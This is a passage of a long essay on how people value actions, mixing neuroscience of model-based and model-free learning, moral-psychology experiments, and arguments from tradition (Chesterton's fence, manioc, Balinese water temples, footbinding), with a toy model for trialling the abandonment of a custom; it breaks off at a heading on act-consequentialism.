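Neuroscientists distinguish at least three ways that people and other animals value possible actions. In model-based valuation, an animal predicts the result of an act and values the act by that result. "Model" here means any picture of what causes what, and Maya's table is an elaborate example. In model-free valuation, the animal values an act by how well acts of that kind have turned out before, without predicting its result. Pavlovian valuation is an inborn tendency to approach some things, such as food, and withdraw from others, such as a source of pain.

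Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese worth 10 to it. Somebody then poisons the cheese, and the rat eats some in a different cage and falls ill, which makes the cheese worth −20. A rat that uses model-based valuation can put the two facts together. Pressing the lever brings cheese, and the cheese is now bad, so it leaves the lever alone. A rat that relies on model-free valuation has stored only the number 10 for pressing the lever. It has no record that the 10 came from cheese, so it keeps pressing. Its stored value changes only when it presses again and suffers the result:

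new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.2, the first poisoned meal from the lever lowers the value to 10 + 0.2 × (−20 − 10) = 4. The second lowers it to 4 + 0.2 × (−20 − 4) = −0.8, which gives the rat its first reason to stop.

Real rats can behave in both ways. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food and then ate until they were full. Rats with brain damage that blocked model-based control kept pressing. Pavlovian reactions can be even harder to override. When an experimenter made food move away from animals that approached it and towards animals that backed off, the animals couldn't help approaching it.

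The simpler methods survive because prediction takes a lot of computation. The number of possible futures grows with each further step an animal considers, whereas looking up a stored value takes almost no effort.

### The hidden utility function

Luke Muehlhauser, who writes on LessWrong as lukeprog, thought these findings might help with a problem in coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system act on what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better. People's choices violate the conditions for having a utility function, so it was unclear what such a system should extrapolate.

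Muehlhauser drew on a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan to suggest that the inconsistency might come from conflicts among three valuation systems. The model-based system might contain something like a utility function, which the other two obscure. He thought that on reflection he might accept its preferences as his real values and reject the rest as the output of "dumb systems" that evolved because they needed little computation. He was tentative about this, and said that nobody yet knew whether the model-based system used a coherent utility function.

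Muehlhauser's post originally quoted Yudkowsky as welcoming the idea like an enormous gift basket left at his front door. Yudkowsky objected that he had said something significantly different, and Muehlhauser removed the quotation. Yudkowsky had been suspicious of the idea because it was so convenient. He expected that if they kept only the tidy system, someone would gleefully point out that "love and friendship" had been in the systems they threw away.

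Several commenters gave reasons to share his suspicion. One pointed out that natural selection acted only on the combined output of the three systems, so the model-based system might give something far too low a value without evolution correcting it, as long as the combined result was good enough. Another distinguished wanting from liking and worried that, if much of people's fun comes from instinctive behaviour, they might not enjoy a world built to match their plans. Muehlhauser replied that, on reflection, people would want to redesign their minds so that getting what they wanted gave them pleasure.

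Others doubted that anyone could separate the systems, since a plan often includes a step that the planner doesn't understand but that worked last time. One commenter read as much of Dayan's chapter as he could find and thought Dayan had inferred the three systems mainly from behaviour, with a little standard neuroscience added. Another thought that people would, on reflection, reject most of what all three systems produced.

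Another difficulty is that both kinds of learning start from what the animal finds rewarding, though they calculate value differently. The poisoned cheese is bad for both rats once they have eaten it. If Maya finds it rewarding to see Tom cheer up, that can affect both her forecast of tonight's visit and her habit of visiting. She could therefore give up the habit and still love Tom, and her forecast alone would not explain why his mood matters to her.

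A stored value also resembles loyalty only for a while. If a nurse tells Maya that Tom will sleep all evening, her forecast changes at once, but she may still feel drawn to the hospital because earlier visits went well, which looks like devotion. After a month of visits to a sleeping friend, though, a purely model-free value would fade, as it did for the rat. Someone who keeps visiting through a long illness must be relying on more than a value learned from pleasant visits.

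A later experiment gives Yudkowsky's worry some support. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) analysed the behaviour of 36 people, who each chose between pictures 272 times. Some choices could lead to a painful electric shock for the participant, and others to a shock for a stranger. Each picture usually led to one further set of options, but about 30 per cent of the time it led to a different set. If a shock followed one of these rare switches, someone predicting results would see that the first choice was not to blame and would repeat it, whereas someone relying on model-free learning would abandon it.

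Lockwood and colleagues estimated how much each participant relied on model-based learning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.55 when participants were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. People who gave up model-free learning would therefore lose more of what guides them when protecting others than when protecting themselves. But the difference is modest, and it concerns how participants learned which picture to avoid. It doesn't show where their concern for the stranger came from.

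### Are moral rules only old habits?

In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed that people's rule-like moral judgements come partly from the simpler systems. Both discussed cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would flip a switch to divert it to a track where it will kill one person, but they would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same. Cushman's explanation is that people store a low value for pushing others because it has usually ended badly since childhood, whereas they have no such history with flipping a switch.

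Ayars reviews Cushman's evidence, including an experiment in which participants pretended to harm someone by smacking a baby doll against a table or pointing a fake gun at an experimenter. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, even though they knew nobody would get hurt. They reacted more strongly when they performed these acts than when they watched them, which suggests they disliked the act itself and were not simply imagining an injury.

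Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, compares the three systems to experts who each vote for an act. She uses the Pavlovian system to explain why people object more to killing someone as a means than as a side effect. When people think through the results of an act, they may stop following a line of thought when it reaches a painful result. Suppose each life saved counts as 1 and each death as −1. If diverting a trolley saves five people but kills a man on a side track, the rescue and his death are on separate branches of the decision tree. A person who cuts off the branch with the death still counts the five lives, and values the act at 5 instead of 4. If the man's body has to stop the trolley, the rescue comes after his death on the same branch. Cutting off that branch at his death removes both, so the act seems to be worth 0.

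If accounts like these explained all of morality, Abe's reluctance to break his promise might be no wiser than the rat's attachment to the lever. Ayars gives three reasons to doubt Cushman's account.

People dislike many acts without thinking them wrong. In Ayars's example, an armed robber bursts into Sam's favourite café while he is there. Sam may never want to enter a café again, but he won't disapprove of people who do. The participants who smacked the doll presumably didn't think they were doing wrong either. Ayars suggests that to judge an act wrong, people must also recognise that it breaks a rule, though a learned aversion may add force to that recognition.

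On Cushman's account, people with different histories should also judge differently, but they don't seem to. About 90 per cent of people condemn pushing the man, as do children as young as three. Boys use and see more violence than girls, so men should have a stronger aversion to pushing, but a study of 8,778 people found that men were slightly more willing to approve of such acts. People also object just as much to pushing the man with a long pole, though few can have learned to avoid doing that.

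Ayars's last objection concerns the distinction between means and side effects. Learning from past results can explain it only if intended harm led to worse results in a person's past than harm she merely foresaw. But a victim's death is the same result in both cases, and a child who knowingly breaks other things while grabbing a toy from a shelf is likely to be scolded, just as she would be for breaking them on purpose. Ayars notes that this objection has less force against Crockett, whose explanation relies on pruning and not on past punishments.

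These objections are compatible with learned aversion being one part of moral judgement. They also matter for the table, because people can state the rules they recognise. Abe can say that he gave Dora his word, so when his table leaves that out, it omits a value he is consciously aware of.

### What people do when they deliberate

Muehlhauser's proposal fits with a popular theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene, which holds that quick intuition produces judgements about duties and rights, while slow deliberation produces utilitarian ones. If Greene is right, a person who trusts her explicit reasoning will tend to become a utilitarian.

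In *On the Wrong Track*, Kahane (2012) argues that this theory misreads what people are doing when they think hard. Seeing that five is more than one takes little thought, so the effort must go into something else. People who approve of pushing the man mostly call it permissible, whereas a utilitarian would call it required. Kahane thinks they are weighing a duty to save people against a duty not to harm anyone, and concluding that the first is weightier in this case. Weighing duties this way is characteristic of W. D. Ross's ethics and not of utilitarianism, which recognises only one duty.

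Kahane and colleagues tested this with a brain-imaging study that included cases where the duty-based answer is counterintuitive, such as refusing to tell a lie that would prevent harm. They called an answer intuitive if at least 13 of 18 independent judges had given it without reflection. Brain activity differed mainly between intuitive and counterintuitive answers, and hardly at all between utilitarian and duty-based ones. Participants found counterintuitive answers harder but did not take longer over them, which only partly supports the idea that such answers take more deliberation.

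Patil and colleagues (2021) defend the link between reasoning and utilitarian choices, but concede that earlier evidence for it was much less consistent than the evidence linking emotion to the opposite choices. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports three experiments that fit Kahane's view better. Participants who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, but they also became more sensitive to costs and benefits in only one of the experiments.

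Intuition may also be less simple than Muehlhauser assumed. In *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) give the example of a driver who always takes Exit 1 because it leads to the cheapest petrol, then learns that the cheapest petrol is now at Exit 2. On the usual theory, her gut feeling should keep favouring Exit 1 until she has tried Exit 2. But in three experiments with 2,572 people, automatic evaluations also drew on knowledge of what leads to what. An earlier study found no such effect, but it used imaginary social groups that brought participants points or losses. Melnikoff and Kurdi argue that participants had come to see one group as morally better, and had no reason to change their minds when the experimenters rearranged the payoffs.

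If they are right, Maya's unease about leaving Tom alone could include a quick and fairly sophisticated forecast. She can't explain the unease, but that would not show it was a crude habit.

### Learning when to trust a rule

People can also learn how much to rely on calculation. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) ran four experiments with 2,328 participants. Each participant faced 13 dilemmas based on historical events, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. One option followed a moral rule, and the other looked better on a simple count of costs and benefits. After each choice, participants read what happened. For one group, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and the rule always turned out badly, while the other group saw the reverse.

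| First experiment | Chose the cost-benefit option in the first dilemma | Chose it in the last dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation always turned out well | 51.8% | 68.2% |
| Following rules always turned out well | 55.7% | 44.3% |

The lesson sometimes affected donations of real money. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional medical research. Those who had seen calculation succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 from the other group. A larger experiment with 834 people found no clear effect on donations overall, but it did find one among participants whose choices suggested that they had learned about the two methods in general, not just about whether to act or do nothing. The last experiment found the same effect among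 such participants about two hours later, in what they thought was an unrelated study.

Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) asked which kind of learning was involved in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*. In their task, 130 people made 125 choices about where to send a runaway wagon. One track led to a colleague whom the wagon might kill, and the other to a reservoir where it might spread a disease likely to kill about two people. A faulty computer sent the wagon the wrong way 30 per cent of the time, so participants could learn either from what usually followed a choice (model-based) or from whether the last choice had ended well (model-free). They did both, with an average weight of 45 per cent on model-based learning. Since every trial used the same two tracks, some participants may have been learning about the tracks rather than about rules and calculation.

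Maier and colleagues suggest that people who insist on rules whatever the consequences may have learned to do so from consequences. On this account, a rule summarises how past cases turned out, which is the view of rules that Rawls rejected for promising. This could well explain why Abe trusts the rule, but not why Dora can demand the van from him, since she could demand it even if every promise he had kept before had ended badly.

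Participants in the experiments also learned the result of every choice at once, and one method always worked better, which is rarely the case in life. Maier and colleagues say they don't know whether rules or calculation work better in real life, and they expect this sort of learning to work best when feedback is frequent, prompt and accurate. Maya can see tonight whether Tom is pleased, but she may never find out whether he would have trusted her with a worse secret if she had come more often.

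### The limits of explanation

Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, gives a general reason to trust judgements that people can't explain. In *Limits to Legibility*, a post on LessWrong, he compares human thinking to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, and a person can follow the search as a sequence of board positions. It also uses a neural network to estimate how promising each position is. The estimate depends on a huge number of earlier games, and nobody can trace it back to particular ones.

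A programmer could make AlphaGo produce explanations by having it pick out a few lines of play that agree with the network's estimate. A listener might find the explanations convincing, but would learn very little about why the program chose its move. Kulveit thinks people often similarly reach a conclusion by a process they can't inspect, then construct an argument for it. If they still hold the conclusion after somebody refutes the argument, the argument wasn't their real reason.

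He therefore sees a danger in demanding explanations for everything. In his example, someone has a feeling, based on about a hundred people he has met, that a system for organising tasks won't help a certain person. When pressed for a reason, he instead cites some research he saw on Twitter. His friend points out that the studies are weak, and he drops his judgement even though it wasn't based on them. Similarly, a Go master who played only the moves he could best justify would become a weaker player.

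In a later comment on the post, Kulveit applied this to effective altruism. He suggested that its problems may most commonly come from trying to use explicit moral argument to replace inarticulate processes that can represent values such as caring. He added that such argument is subject to "memetic pressure", meaning that arguments can spread because they are catchy rather than right. He made the remark briefly and gave no cases to support it, but it describes a risk for Maya. If she can't say what a visit is for beyond cheering Tom up, and a friend convinces her that a phone call would cheer him up as much, she may stop going without ever finding out what she valued.

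The comparison with Go has an important limit. AlphaGo's network learned from games with a winner and a loser, so its programmers could check how well it played, but there is no comparable score for caring. Kulveit notices a version of this problem when experts on AI safety disagree. He compares them to two Go masters who disagree about a position but can't settle it by playing each other.

### Telling care from prejudice

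People also acquire prejudices they can't explain, and these can feel just like good judgement. A manager may feel strongly that applicants from a certain neighbourhood won't fit in. If she has to give reasons, she may discover that she has none, which is one of the best arguments for requiring people to explain their judgements.

Kulveit's advice provides a partial test. Someone who can't explain a judgement can still say what experience it comes from and how often similar judgements have proved correct. In the better version of his example, the speaker says that he has met a hundred people and that such feelings have been right more than half the time.

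A useful track record has to include cases in which the judgement could have failed and the person would have noticed. Suppose the manager has hired 20 people from other neighbourhoods and 18 have done well. She may take this as proof that her instincts are good, but her record could not have shown that she was wrong about the neighbourhood she distrusts, because she has never hired anyone from there.

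UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026) describes Falk Lieder's research on how people learn from their past choices. Those who attend mainly to the effects on their own group become more tribal, while those who attend to the effects on distant people give them more consideration later. Guiding participants through the most significant consequences of a past decision reduced this bias. People can therefore use explicit reasoning to correct an intuition that leaves out some of those affected, even if reasoning couldn't have produced the intuition.

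Maya's sense that Tom is worse than he admits does well on these tests, because it comes from years of knowing him, he has sometimes told her she was wrong, and she can ask the nurse. But her feeling that she ought not to leave him alone isn't a prediction, so no later event can show that it was correct. She can ask whether she would still feel it if she weren't worried about looking like a bad friend, and whether Tom wants her there. The manager could imagine the same application with a different address, and ask the applicant about whatever worries her. If her doubts disappear when the address changes, she has learned that they depended on the address, which she could not have learned from her 18 successes.

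## Deciding whether to drop an inherited practice

The manager could test her doubts about an applicant by imagining a different address, but no test that simple will show whether a community's custom matters when none of its members can explain it. A modeller who scores the custom only by its known effects leaves out any that nobody has noticed. Several writers have argued that this error makes people too ready to give up inherited practices.

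### The argument from tradition

Edmund Burke wrote in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". The economist Friedrich Hayek later explained how a rule could contain knowledge that its followers lack. Groups try different rules, often by accident, and the groups with better rules grow or attract imitators. Later generations then follow rules whose advantages nobody ever worked out.

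In *Rationalism in Politics* (1947), the philosopher Michael Oakeshott distinguished knowledge that can be written down from knowledge that people learn by working beside someone who has it. A cookery book, for example, is useful only to someone who already knows something about cooking. A reformer who writes down the rules of a practice and discards the rest may therefore lose part of what made it work.

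James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes what happened when officials simplified things they didn't understand. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first crop grew well, partly because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. The second did much worse, but trees grow so slowly that the damage took about a century to become clear.

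The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the most detailed evidence for the argument in *The Secret of Our Success*. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) on Slate Star Codex repeats Henrich's stories of European explorers who starved where local people lived well. Alexander also recounts how ancient Mexicans soaked maize in water with burnt seashells, a step that Europeans and Americans left out for four hundred years. Some three million Americans developed vitamin deficiencies as a result, and up to 100,000 died. Scientists did not identify the vitamins involved until 1937.

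### Chesterton's fence

In *The Thing* (1929), the writer G. K. Chesterton argued that reformers should find out why something exists before they remove it. He imagined two reformers who come across a fence built across a road. One sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. The other, who is more intelligent, refuses to let him until he can say what the fence is for, since somebody must have had a reason to put it up. Once the first reformer knows the reason, he may decide that it was a bad one or no longer applies, and take the fence down.

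Chesterton's rule is less conservative than it sounds, because it lets a reformer drop any practice after inquiring into the reason for it. But the rule suits practices that someone designed on purpose. If Hayek and Henrich are right, many customs developed without anyone designing them, and a reformer who insists on finding the original reason may search forever or accept a false one.

A food taboo in Fiji, where pregnant women avoid eating shark, illustrates the second danger. In *The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (2010), Joseph and Natalie Henrich found that Fijian taboos for pregnant and breastfeeding women pick out the most toxic sea creatures. They estimated that the taboos cut a woman's risk of fish poisoning by 30 per cent during pregnancy and 60 per cent while she is breastfeeding. But when anthropologists pressed the women for a reason, they eventually said that eating shark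 would give their babies shark skin. A reformer who saw that this explanation was false could wrongly conclude that the taboo was useless.

They also found that some of the taboos gave no such protection, so a woman who followed them all gave up some safe food. The women may have known more than they told the anthropologists. A commenter under Benquo's *Reason isn't magic* (2019) compared the story about shark skin to parents telling a child that her face will stick if she pulls faces, when they know their real reason is that it's rude.

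### Manioc

Henrich's best-known example is manioc, a root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the bitter kind to separate it into liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and let the fibre and starch sit for two more days before baking them. The work takes women about a quarter of their day.

Suppose a Tukanoan mother looks for a shortcut in preparing manioc. She finds that boiling the root removes the bitter taste and prevents vomiting and diarrhoea, so the other traditional steps seem unnecessary. If she dropped them, her family would show signs of chronic poisoning only years or decades later, and she would have little reason to blame the manioc. The plant's history in Africa provides a rough test of this thought experiment. Portuguese traders took manioc to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the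 method for preparing it. Some African groups have since developed good methods, but chronic cyanide poisoning remains a serious problem there.

Alexander concluded that for nearly all of history "using reason would get you killed". Benquo objected to treating reason and tradition as opponents, and saw faster manioc preparation as a trade-off. People who skip the long process save hours of work each day, which may be worth some risk to their health, especially if they are short of food. The commenter who raised the point about shark skin added that Amazonian farmers had bred manioc for thousands of years, which would be hard to do without knowing what they were selecting for. He also cited outbreaks in which people fell ill within hours of eating manioc.

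Henrich was writing about the slow poisoning that remains a danger after boiling has prevented the quick kind, so those outbreaks don't count against his argument. But the commenter's broader account is plausible. People may have tried things, watched what happened and taught their children what they learned, without always passing on the reason. If so, the Tukanoan method is a product of reasoning, though the mother looking for a shortcut still couldn't tell which steps her family needs.

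### Rice and water temples

In Bali, the government replaced an inherited practice on a large scale. Balinese farmers grow rice on terraces fed by shared canals. Those who use the same water source belong to an association called a subak, and neighbouring subaks meet at water temples to make offerings and agree when to plant. Lansing and Miller (2004) explain in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* that when farmers over a wide area leave their fields empty at the same time, pests lose their habitat and the farmers lose only about 1 per cent of the crop to them. Under continual cropping, losses can exceed 50 per cent. But farmers who plant together also need water at the same time, and those downstream may run short.

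Lansing and Miller's model has two farmers, who would each harvest 1 unit of crop in ideal conditions. If they plant at the same time, the upstream farmer still harvests 1, but the downstream farmer loses some of his crop to drought. If they plant at different times, both lose some to pests. If drought destroys 0.3 units and pests destroy 0.5, planting together yields 1 upstream and 0.7 downstream, while planting apart yields 0.5 each, so both farmers prefer to plant together. They only need to agree on a date, and a temple can help them do that without any power to enforce it.

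If pests reduce a harvest by only 0.2, however, the downstream farmer would rather plant apart and harvest 0.8, although the two farmers' total harvest would then be 1.6 instead of 1.7. The upstream farmer may then have to give up some water to win his cooperation.

In the 1970s, on the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, the government required farmers to grow new high-yielding varieties two or three times a year. By 1977 farmers had planted them on 70 per cent of the terraces in south-central Bali and stopped coordinating through the temples. Harvests improved at first, according to the business school INSEAD, but within a year or two local officials were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and pest outbreaks. Farmers switched to a variety that resisted the brown planthopper, but a virus attacked it, and the next variety succumbed to another disease. Harvests fell sharply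 between 1982 and 1985, and some areas lost nearly the whole crop. Harvests recovered when farmers went back to planting together. Officials who had called the temples a "rice cult" later supported the temples' role in pest control.

Lansing and Miller call this a natural experiment, but the government changed many things at once. *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* lists new seeds and heavy use of fertilizers and pesticides as well as the new schedule. Pesticides can also kill the insects that eat pests. Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, reports that the anthropologist Andrew Vayda accused Lansing of confirmation bias and proposed other causes for the outbreaks. Vayda also pointed out that the two main insect pests had been much less of a threat before the Green Revolution. The recovery counts in Lansing's favour, though it doesn't show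 how much of the damage came from bypassing the temples.

The farmers also seem to have understood a good deal of what they were doing, and the officials could have learned much of it by asking them. Old Balinese manuscripts mention rice pests, and when Lansing and Miller surveyed farmers, they found that upstream and downstream farmers had different worries, as the model predicts.

The episode is better evidence for the shared schedule than for the offerings. Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside (2017), in *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*, note that the rites are a heavy burden on households' time and money, and that only some of them help directly with planting dates. Others may build the solidarity that stops farmers from stealing water, much as strict rules may have helped religious communes to last. But the historical record has so many gaps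 that Brooks and colleagues had to use hypothetical scenarios to explain how the rites arose.

### Replacing an understanding with a price

Sometimes the older practice is only an unwritten understanding. Private day-care centres in Haifa closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late, a teacher stayed behind with the children. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who were often late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late arrivals at ten centres over 20 weeks. Six of the centres, picked at random, introduced a fine at the start of the fifth week and dropped it at the start of the seventeenth. The fine was 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late.

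| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Six centres with a fine | Four centres without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, parents didn't know what a manager might do if they were late too often. Once it was introduced, they concluded that paying a few shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after it was cancelled. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, describes a different explanation, that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. Parents may therefore have lost their fear of a worse penalty or their sense of obligation, and either loss could explain why cancelling the fine didn't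 bring back the old behaviour.

The study followed parents for only four weeks after the fine ended, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have kept people on time. A French city that fined late parents got the opposite result. It had involved parents in planning the fine and explained how lateness affected the staff, so parents were reminded of their obligation as well as charged for being late. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and parents knew the city could exclude their children as a last resort.

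In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee studied what happens when a government offers to pay for something people might have accepted as a civic duty. They interviewed about 300 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a possible site for a nuclear waste facility, and 50.8 per cent said they would accept the facility. When the interviewers added a yearly payment of several thousand francs to each resident, only 24.6 per cent accepted, and raising the offer changed almost nobody's mind.

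These were answers to a survey, and a real payment might have tempted more people. Residents could also have taken the offer as a sign that the store was dangerous, though Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found little evidence of this. In a later Swiss survey, gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71 per cent of respondents agreed that the host region should get a reward if it wasn't excessive. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because most of them were thinking about somebody else's region. People can also approve of thanking a village that has accepted a burden but dislike an attempt to buy its consent.

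### Customs that did harm

Henrich and his readers mostly discuss customs that turned out to be useful, and these are weak evidence about customs in general. Suppose a region has 200 unexplained customs and ten of them prevent disease. An anthropologist could fill a book with those ten, and a reader might conclude that most of the others were probably useful too. The Fijian study is more informative than a collection of striking cases because it examined a whole set of taboos and reported the ones that didn't help.

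Some harmful customs have lasted for centuries. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, crippling many of them. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) that the custom survived because no family could safely give it up alone. A daughter with natural feet might not find a husband. From the 1890s, reformers asked parents to pledge together that they wouldn't bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In one rural district, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to almost none in 1919. Families had kept to the custom because others did, like the Chinese families who each paid for a lavish coffin because their neighbours did.

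Alexander points out that cultures also develop ways to stop people questioning tradition, such as treating anyone who doesn't conform as a witch. He thinks this protects customs like manioc preparation. But fear of being called a witch would keep people following a harmful custom just as well, so a custom's survival under such threats is weak evidence that it does any good.

Brooks and colleagues describe when a custom that burdens individuals can be expected to spread because it helps their group. The custom must benefit the group more than it burdens the members, groups must differ from one another more than members of the same group do, and the custom's spread must depend on its results. An old custom that everyone in a region has to follow may never have met the last two conditions.

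A custom can also work well for the people who enforce it and badly for everyone else. Mary Wollstonecraft made this objection to Burke, arguing that his reverence for what is old would keep slavery in place forever. The Balinese temples may be another example. Lansing describes farmers running their own irrigation, but Hauser-Schäublin argues that lords helped manage it and that rival dynasties used the major temples to compete for supremacy. If she is right, some of what households paid for may have benefited the lords more than the rice harvest.

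### Values as hardened rules of thumb

Many people value a custom for its own sake, whatever purpose it once served. Alexander suggests how this could happen in *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, on Slate Star Codex. People start with a practical problem that few of them can analyse, such as avoiding sexually transmitted disease. They acquire a feeling that steers them away from the danger, then explain the feeling by an invisible quality, "purity". Finally they value purity for its own sake, even when it no longer protects anyone.

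He estimates that about a tenth of city-dwellers had syphilis before antibiotics, and that it killed up to a fifth of those infected. A purity code could therefore have saved many lives, though he notes that such codes usually reflected men's interests. Someone with condoms and a reliable test can now deal with the risk directly. People who follow the code still condemn a healthy person who has had many partners, which is a serious drawback if the code's only purpose was to prevent disease.

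This seems to favour replacing old values with explicit models, but Alexander also gives a warning from medicine. Doctors once designed a fluid to feed patients whose digestive systems had failed, and included everything they knew to be necessary. Many of the patients developed an unusual form of diabetes and died. The doctors eventually discovered that people need chromium, which nobody had noticed because almost any normal diet contains enough of it.

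Alexander raises the harder question of whether to keep a value whose original purpose is gone. People may love forests because their ancestors needed fertile land. Most would still want to keep Yellowstone after learning this, even though they can now buy their food. Concern for other people's suffering may likewise have begun as a way of gaining allies, and few utilitarians would give it up for that reason. So explaining where a value came from doesn't settle whether to keep it. The brother in the mourning family could learn how the custom began and still feel bound by it.

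### What a trial can show

If a practice matters for its effects, a modeller can allow for effects that nobody has identified. Suppose twenty villages hold a yearly rite that costs them 5 in total and has no known benefit. A modeller who counted only known effects would recommend dropping it. But the villagers think there is a 10 per cent chance that it prevents a loss of 100 a year, spread evenly among them.

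| Choice | Result if the rite does nothing (90%) | Result if it prevents the loss (10%) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it everywhere | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Drop it everywhere | 0 | −100 | −10 |
| Drop it in one village | −4.75 | −9.75 | −5.25 |

Dropping the rite everywhere makes the villages worse off by 5 a year on average. A trial in one village reduces that average loss to 0.25 a year and may show whether the rite matters. If the trial gave a certain answer, the villages would have a 90 per cent chance of learning that they would be better off by 5 a year without the rite, an average gain of 4.5 a year after the trial. The model can therefore support caution, as long as its user accepts that a practice may have unknown functions.

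The recommendation depends heavily on the 10 per cent chance that the rite matters. If the villages can't run a trial, they should keep the rite only when that chance is above 5 per cent. A traditionalist could defend any custom by imagining a large enough disaster that it might prevent. But the rite might also do hidden harm, and if it were equally likely to cause a loss of 100, the two possibilities would cancel out and the villages should drop it. Its defenders need some reason to think that a hidden benefit is more likely than hidden harm, such as evidence that villages without the rite have tended to do worse.

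A trial can also mislead. Suppose that, if the rite does matter, the trial has only an even chance of revealing the loss before it ends. If the villagers see no harm, the chance that the rite matters falls from 10 per cent to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3 per cent

This is still just above 5 per cent, so they should keep the rite even after a trial without it appears to succeed. A ten-year trial of boiled manioc could easily end this way, and so could a trial of spruce forests.

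A trial can also mislead if too few people take part. If the rite works by keeping everyone out of the fields while pests die, one village might safely ignore it because its nineteen neighbours still starve the pests. The villagers would then conclude that the rite was useless, and all twenty villages would lose their crops when they gave it up. Conversely, a single family that stopped footbinding might see its daughter remain unmarried and decide that the custom was necessary, although everyone would have been better off if all families had stopped together.

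### Checks before dropping a practice

1. Ask the people who keep the practice what they think would go wrong without it, including those who do the work. If they give a false explanation, look for other effects before concluding that there are none.
2. Look at groups that gave it up or never had it. Kantu farmers in Borneo choose their plots by watching birds, which Henrich thinks protects them by making the choice random. The custom is missing or less developed among groups in northern Borneo that irrigate their rice, for whom random choice is less useful. That pattern is better evidence than the age of the custom.
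3. Find out who pays for it, who gains and who may refuse. When a custom cripples children, their injury is certain and any hidden benefit is a guess, so nobody should wait for a complete explanation before stopping it.
4. Change one part at a time if the parts can be separated. Balinese farmers could have tried a new variety of rice while keeping their shared fallow period, and would have had a better idea of what caused any losses.
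5. Before starting a trial, decide how long a loss might take to appear and how many people would have to change together. The people taking part should agree to the risk, since they will bear most of any loss.
6. Ask whether people could go back. The mourning family could try a simpler New Year and return to the old one if they missed it. They can bury their father only once, so they would have to learn from families who have already held a simpler funeral.

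## Choosing whether the model decides or only judges

The mourning family could make these checks once, settle on a form of funeral, and follow it without calculating again. They would be using the model to judge the practice, not to make decisions within it. Consequentialists disagree about how far to take this. Some would use the model only for hard cases, some would use it only to choose rules, and a few accept that people might do best never to think about the model at all.

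| What the model decides | Abe's promise | Maya's visit | The mourning rite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every act | He recalculates on Saturday | She goes if the visit scores highest that evening | Each child works out whether to stop work |
| Only hard cases | He keeps his word unless another duty conflicts with it | She goes out of affection, and calculates only if something else seems as pressing | The children mourn as their parents taught them, but may teach their own children differently |
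| Only the rules | He keeps his word if the best set of rules requires it | She gives friends the special attention that the best rules call for | They keep the rite if the best rules support it |
| Nothing in daily life | He keeps his word because he believes he must | She never thinks about consequentialism | They mourn because they believe they owe it |

### Deciding every act

Act-consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if some available alternative would have better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) says that no serious philosopher now defends calculating the results before every act. Calculating takes effort, and people make mistakes. They would also have reason to distrust one another if they knew that everyone would lie, steal or break promises whenever it seemed best.

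Philosophers disagree about the effect on trust. D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that trust would break down, and Peter Singer and David Lewis argued in 1972 that it would not. Abe's van shows how both could be right. Suppose that taking back the van would do 8 units of good, by getting Bert and Carl to keep their promises. If Dora has cancelled her hired van, letting her down would do 20 units of harm, so Abe keeps his promise. If she still has the hired van, letting her down would do no harm, so he breaks it. Dora can safely cancel, because cancelling gives Abe a reason to keep his promise. But this works only if he judges her loss accurately on Saturday. If he wants the van himself and puts her loss at 5, he will take it back and leave her without one.

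### Deciding only hard cases

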